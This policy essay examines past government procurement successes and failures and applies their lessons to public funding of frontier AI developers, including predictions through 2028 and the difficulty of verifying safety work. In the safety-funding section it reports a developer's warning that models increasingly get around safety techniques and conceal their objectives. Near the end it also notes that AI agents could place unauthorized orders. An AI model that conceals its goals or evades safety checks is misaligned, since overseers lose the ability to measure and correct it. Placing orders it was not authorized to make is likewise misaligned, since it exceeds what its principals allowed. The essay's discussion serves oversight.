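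The government bought the vaccines well but prepared less well for using them once they were authorized. According to HSToday, the program had shipped about 12.4 million doses by December 30, but providers had reported giving only 2.8 million first doses. This fell short of the government's expectations for the year. GAO had recommended in September that the health department set a date for sharing a national distribution plan.

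Its records were also poor. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports that three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion through OTAs for the pandemic by March 2021, including for vaccines. They chose OTAs largely because they could award them quickly, but GAO found that they had failed to label at least $1.6 billion of this as pandemic spending.

The Pentagon also recorded $7.2 billion as going to one firm that managed a consortium. The firm passed nearly all of it to five drug companies, which received between $450 million and $2 billion each. A search of the federal database for those companies would have missed these awards, and Congress and the public had no other way to track them. The vaccines worked despite the poor records, but the records would have made waste much harder to find if the program had gone badly.

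Most agencies could not copy Warp Speed's approach in full, because they cannot afford to back six versions of the same product. The program shows what rival suppliers can achieve when speed matters far more than cost.

### Four protective factors

Four factors recur in these successes. Each has a counterpart in a purchase that lacked it:

| Protective factor | Purchase that had it | Purchase that lacked it |
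|---|---|---|
| Payment tied to observable results | NASA had paid Kistler only $32.1 million when it missed its financing milestone | HealthCare.gov's builder, CGI, lost only about 2 percent of its fee |
| A live alternative | Warp Speed had five other candidates if one failed | NASA has one spacesuit supplier left |
| Technical staff on the buyer's side | NASA's cargo office could call on engineers across the agency | The FBI lacked the expertise to manage the Virtual Case File |
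| The will to stop | NASA dropped Kistler after 14 months | The Space Force canceled OCX, its GPS control system, after more than 13 years and $7 billion |

These few well-known cases were selected because their outcomes are known, so they are only suggestive evidence about causes. NASA's later purchases are a harder test, because the agency used similar methods and got mixed results.

*Payment tied to observable results* limits the buyer's losses but does not make a supplier succeed. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts, worth $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion respectively. SpaceX's capsule was certified in 2020 and has completed 12 crewed missions, while Boeing's capsule, Starliner, is still not certified, according to a June 2026 report by NASA's Office of Inspector General.

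The milestones also have to represent real progress. Auditors questioned $128 million that NASA had paid Boeing too early. Their first recommendation, according to Zimmerman's blog post *NASA's IG*, was that NASA defer further payments where the contract allows it.

*A working alternative* protected NASA when Starliner developed faults during a crewed test flight in 2024. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule. Moving up some SpaceX flights because of Starliner's delays had also cost NASA an extra $17 million by late 2024, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Lack of Redundancy for ISS Operations*. That sum is tiny compared with Boeing's contract, although NASA had to pay for a second spacecraft to have the option.

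NASA also hired two companies to develop spacesuits. One of them, Collins, withdrew by mutual agreement in 2024, after NASA had spent $37 million on its work. NASA now relies on the other, Axiom, which is at least a year and a half late. NASA's Office of Inspector General warned in April 2026 that the suits will not be ready for demonstration until 2031 if testing takes as long as it has in the past. NASA was willing to stop work with both Collins and Kistler, but in Kistler's case it found a replacement within four months.

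The inspector general also concluded that fixed-price service contracts are poorly suited to developing something like a new spacesuit. Such contracts worked for the cargo program, but its companies could also sell their rockets to other customers. That made it easier to attract private money than it would be for spacesuits, which have a much smaller market.

An agency's alternative to a supplier can be to do the work itself. The FBI had no rival version of Sentinel to switch to, but it could take over the project. Maven's later contracts and GSA's USAi platform keep options open more cheaply by letting the government try several suppliers' products before depending on one.

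Technical staff can help only if they see the supplier's data. NASA has plenty of engineers, but it did not use its limited right to examine Boeing's simulator training data before the 2024 flight. NASA's safety panel also found that using fixed-price contracts early in the development of crewed spacecraft had reduced NASA's ability to oversee the technical work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. The freedom that helped SpaceX build a cheap cargo rocket is harder to justify when a mistake could kill the crew.

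Some other pandemic purchases failed, perhaps partly because the buyers knew little about the products. A second GAO report titled *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that officers had to buy unfamiliar goods quickly. The share of contracts that went to companies new to federal work was five times higher in 2020 than in a typical year, and some suppliers could not deliver. The rush and the shortages could also explain these failures, which makes them weaker evidence than the FBI's experience.

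Agencies find it easiest to cancel a contract while they can still do without the product. NASA dropped Kistler when the Shuttle was still flying and the cargo program drew little attention from Congress. About three years later, with the Shuttle about to retire, NASA gave more money to suppliers that were behind schedule. This was reasonable, because canceling would have left the space station with fewer supplies. To keep the option of canceling, an agency has to schedule its most demanding milestones before it retires the old system.

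## What the record predicts for public funding of frontier AI developers

How far this record applies to frontier AI developers depends partly on what the government pays them for. An agency can drop a chatbot within months, but a government that lends money to a developer needs the company to survive. Public money can reach these companies in four main ways:

| Form | Latest public figure | Amount known to reach frontier developers |
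|---|---|---|
| Buying access | $7.2 billion committed under contracts described as AI | No published total |
| Prototype agreements | $800 million in ceilings | About $8 million in recorded commitments |
| Research and computing partnerships | More than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission | No published total |
| Loans and equity | A $620 million Pentagon loan commitment to a rare-earth company | Apparently none |

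The total value of contracts for access to AI is a poor guide to how much developers receive. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 contracts, dated September 2023 to March 2026, whose descriptions included "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The sample includes AI projects by any company and leaves out models that agencies buy inside other software. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, almost all of it at the Pentagon, but agencies had committed only about 8 percent of that.

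Civilian agencies have paid the developers almost nothing. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of its Gemini models and extended the deal after it expired in November. Anthropic kept its $1 offer open until the end of October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). OpenAI has already moved to charging by usage.

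### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The White House has announced more than $5 billion for the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Some of that may not be new cash, because the 15 or more agencies involved are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards. Lockwood, on a personal website, argues that the department relabeled existing programs to reach an earlier total of $320 million. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that the department is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

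Much of the support goes from companies to the government. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The credits may cost the companies much less than their face value. They also work like an introductory discount, since researchers who build their projects around one company's model will find it harder to switch to another when the credits run out.

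The department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including all four frontier developers that hold Pentagon prototype agreements. The department's agreements are memorandums of understanding, and products made for the mission are supposed to be "architecture-agnostic," according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). That should make it easier to move work between types of computer, but it doesn't guarantee that a project can replace one developer's model with another's.

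Companies also take part in the mission's research awards. Large teams applying to a $293 million funding call had to include a private partner, and Wilkinson reported that companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the first 278 awards. The department announced another $159 million in October (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). These totals do not show how much of the money goes to frontier developers.

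### Loans and equity

There appears to be no publicly known federal loan to a frontier AI developer or federal stake in one. But the Pentagon now lends to and invests in other technology companies. Its largest conditional loan commitment is to the rare-earth start-up Vulcan Elements, according to a letter from senators to the department's inspector general (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

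A government stake in a developer would create a conflict of interest that an ordinary purchase does not. The government would gain when the developer sold more, and might lose money if it restricted an unsafe model. A large loan would have a similar effect. The government could also become unable to let the borrower fail, just as NASA could not let its late cargo suppliers fail.

Officials' private investments raise a related problem. The senators wrote that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, held between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock when the department gave xAI its prototype agreement, and later sold it under a federal ethics order for a $24 million profit. They asked the inspector general to review this and other awards, but their request is not a finding of wrongdoing.

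### Public money and private revenue

Public money is a very small part of the developers' income. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion and Anthropic's about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), although the two companies have calculated revenue differently. At that rate, Anthropic took about 16 minutes to bring in as much as the $2 million the Pentagon had committed to it, and about 26 hours to match the full $200 million ceiling.

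The gap has widened quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion. The ceiling was about 4 percent of that, but it is about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

Private investment is larger still. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and $637 billion in computing commitments. The whole Genesis Mission would cover less than 1 percent of those commitments. Federal purchases are therefore unlikely to decide whether the leading developers survive, but they can still do serious harm if an agency uses a bad system for benefits, medical care or targeting.

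### How well the record transfers

Several conditions behind earlier failures are also present in AI purchases. The Pentagon's prototype agreements describe activities more clearly than results. Only a few companies make the most capable models. Agencies have lost many of the technical staff who could test those models, and the government has redacted much of the text describing what it ordered. This secrecy makes the other problems harder to correct, because it keeps offices from learning from mistakes in each other's contracts.

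Other features of the AI market have no close parallel in the cases auditors studied. They affect the risk of overpaying differently from the risk of buying something that does not work.

*A large commercial market* gives developers a reason to keep their general products good, since private customers will notice if a model writes worse emails. This weakens the warning for routine office work but strengthens it for specialized government work, because few private customers will notice if a model misreads disability claims or picks the wrong target. The commercial market also leaves the Pentagon with less bargaining power over AI developers than it may have over weapons makers.

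Vendor lock-in is less of a risk with frontier AI models than past procurements suggest, because the models have several close rivals. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, whereas the veterans' health department has spent eight years installing one supplier's system. But rival models do much less to prevent dependence on the platform around the model.

Replacing products within months limits the damage from a poor choice, since a bad model will soon be obsolete. But it also strengthens the warning about quality, because it leaves less time to test each model. Suppose the benefits agency's supplier installs a new model every 13 weeks and the agency needs six weeks to test it. The agency either uses an untested model almost half the time or keeps an older one running while it tests, which the contract may not allow.

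Rapidly falling prices make a ruinously expensive renewal less likely. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that trend held for an agency's work, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year. This strengthens the case against long fixed-price contracts. OpenAI's deal with GSA largely avoids the problem because agencies pay half the standard price, though their bills can still rise with use.

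The warning about quality therefore applies almost fully to frontier AI, and the warning about price and lock-in only in part. An agency that buys from a frontier developer is more likely to pay a fair price for something nobody has properly checked than to repeat the veterans' health-record program, which had a rising contract ceiling and a single supplier.

AI agents with access to ordering systems could place unauthorized orders, as HealthCare.gov's program staff did, but much faster. Older software rarely posed this risk. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organization using it, and that human reviewers may not keep up with autonomous systems.

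### Six predictions to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are judgments because they cannot be calculated from the audits, which probably overrepresent failures. If a prediction's condition is not met, the prediction counts as neither right nor wrong.

| If | Then | Probability | Sign by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA keeps offering rival models | Agencies pay more than under the near-free offers, but no more than large private customers | 80% | GSA's prices and usage data |
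| The Pentagon orders production work based on the 2025 prototypes | At least one developer gets it without a new competition | 85% | The signed agreement or a notice to Congress |
| Auditors examine a military use of a frontier model in detail | They find no measurable minimum standard for an important use | 75% | A published audit |
| The Pentagon drops another frontier developer | It replaces the model within a year but keeps the platform around it | 70% | Official dates and platform renewals |
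| The federal technical workforce stays below its 2024 size | Auditors at two or more agencies find that staff kept using important AI systems without retesting new versions | 75% | Inspector general or GAO reports |
| An agency pays a developer mainly for safety work | It publishes no independent measurement of risk before and after | 75% | The agency's published results |

*Renewal prices* should rise because the first offers were far below normal prices. But they should level off near normal commercial prices, because agencies can easily switch between chat tools when GSA also offers competing models. OpenAI has to give GSA data on usage and savings, and the agreement includes a progress check after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). GSA will therefore be able to check the prediction for at least one supplier, but outsiders can do so only if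 GSA publishes the data.

*Production without a new competition* is likely. The law allows it once a company completes a competitively awarded prototype, and federal records list all four agreements as competed. An overworked agreements officer may not have time for a new competition, and the supplier will have learned about the department's needs during the prototype. Skipping the competition may be a good choice if the prototype passed a demanding test. The department's own records of such contracts are unreliable, so outsiders will need the agreement itself or a notice to Congress to tell whether this has happened.

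*Missing standards* occur when officials put off a hard decision, as they did with the Army headset and Maven's first contracts. Setting such standards takes more work when an agency buys a general-purpose model, because it has to set them for each use. But auditors look for missing standards and may find one even in a well-run program, so a single finding would be weak evidence of failure.

*Switching* models should remain easier than switching the platforms around them. This prediction has a lower probability because the Pentagon has made only one such switch, and it had the president's backing and a cooperative supplier.

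Retesting depends on people who understand both the model and the work, so GSA's shared tests cannot replace it. This prediction could be wrong if testing becomes more automated and someone keeps the test cases up to date, even if agencies hire nobody.

### Paying for safety

The result is hardest to observe when the government pays for safety work. The White House budget office has made the robustness, interpretability and controllability of AI a research priority for fiscal 2027, according to GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model produces its answers. An agency that funds safety work usually wants to make a harmful event less likely, but the event may never happen even without the work.

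Testing can provide some evidence. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that:

*failure rate < about 3 / n*

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. This result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption is weakening. Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

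Some safety and security work is much easier to check:

| Work | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known security flaw | Repeat the attack | Whether similar flaws remain |
| Protecting a model from theft | Pay an outside team to try to steal it | Whether a stronger attacker would succeed |
| Building a safety test for others to use | Ask another laboratory to reproduce the results | Whether the test predicts real behavior |
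| Making a model less likely to deceive | Use tests the developer has never seen | Whether the model recognized the tests |
| Briefings and seminars | Count them | Whether anyone became safer |

An agency under pressure to show results will be tempted to pay for the last row. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an agency should not tie a large payment to one safety score. Penalties are no substitute, because a contract can promise compensation that nobody could pay. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

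Public money may also pay for work that a developer would have done anyway. A company with $130 billion in cash does not need a $5 million grant to hire safety researchers. The money would probably achieve more if it paid outsiders to test the developer's models, or paid the developer for something it has little commercial reason to do, such as giving outsiders deeper access or publishing its failures. In Operation Warp Speed, a regulator judged whether the vaccines worked. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI models, so the funding agency has to arrange an independent evaluation itself.

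There is a good argument for leaving some safety research open-ended, because nobody knows which methods will work and open topics served the Air Force's small-business program well. An agency can follow that example with small, fixed-term awards that require researchers to publish enough for others to repeat the work, so that it would learn something even from a failure. The argument is much weaker for a large multiyear grant to one developer that also reports on its own success.

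### Would tighter contracts cost more than they save?

The first objection is that careful contracting takes too long for a product that changes every few months. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years. An agency that waits goes without whatever benefits the tool would have brought.

Stricter terms are worth the wait when:

*value lost per month × months of delay < reduction in the chance of failure × cost of failure*

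Suppose the claims tool would save the benefits agency $500,000 a month. Two months of extra testing and negotiation would then cost $1 million in lost savings. If this work cuts the chance of a $10 million failure from 20 percent to 5 percent, it saves $1.5 million on average and is worth doing. If the tool would instead save $1 million a month, the delay costs $2 million and the objection is right.

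Falling prices offset a little of what a buyer loses by waiting. On Epoch AI's trend, the same capability would be about 35 percent cheaper after two months. But the price of an AI tool is often small compared with the value of the work it does, so the saving will rarely determine whether waiting is worthwhile.

The objection is strongest for small trials. An agency that commits $2 million to a prototype should not spend a year describing the perfect product. It can agree on data rights and exit terms, try the tool on a limited number of claims, and run the demanding test before deciding whether to use it more widely. Standard terms from GSA would also shorten the negotiations. Most of the delay then comes between the trial and production, where a failure would cost far more.

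### Does the government have any leverage?

The second objection is that the government provides too little of developers' revenue to make them accept strict terms. The figures partly support this. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Over 1,900 customers each generated at least $1 million in a year, so a $2 million order makes the Pentagon one of many customers on that scale.

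Developers still have reasons to want government business. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales, and much of its revenue lacks a long-term commitment. Yet some of its infrastructure contracts require it to pay for years whether or not it uses the capacity. A company in that position benefits from almost any customer that pays more than it costs to serve. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A single agency's order may not matter much to either company, but a combined order from the whole government could.

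The government also has powers that do not depend on how much it buys. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Although temporary, the restrictions affected Anthropic far more than losing a $2 million order would have.

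Such powers are a poor way to manage a contract. A benefits official cannot use export controls to get better accuracy on handwritten claims. A court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in their earlier dispute. Threats of this kind may also discourage developers from reporting problems with their own models. A law would be a better way to get safety inspections of every developer.

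For ordinary purchases, an agency gets most of its leverage from being able to switch suppliers. OpenAI's current offer has no minimum order, so the benefits agency can move its claims to another model once it has tested one. Switching requires a rival product, a portable copy of the agency's data and someone with time to run the tests. Spending more with the same developer would provide none of these.
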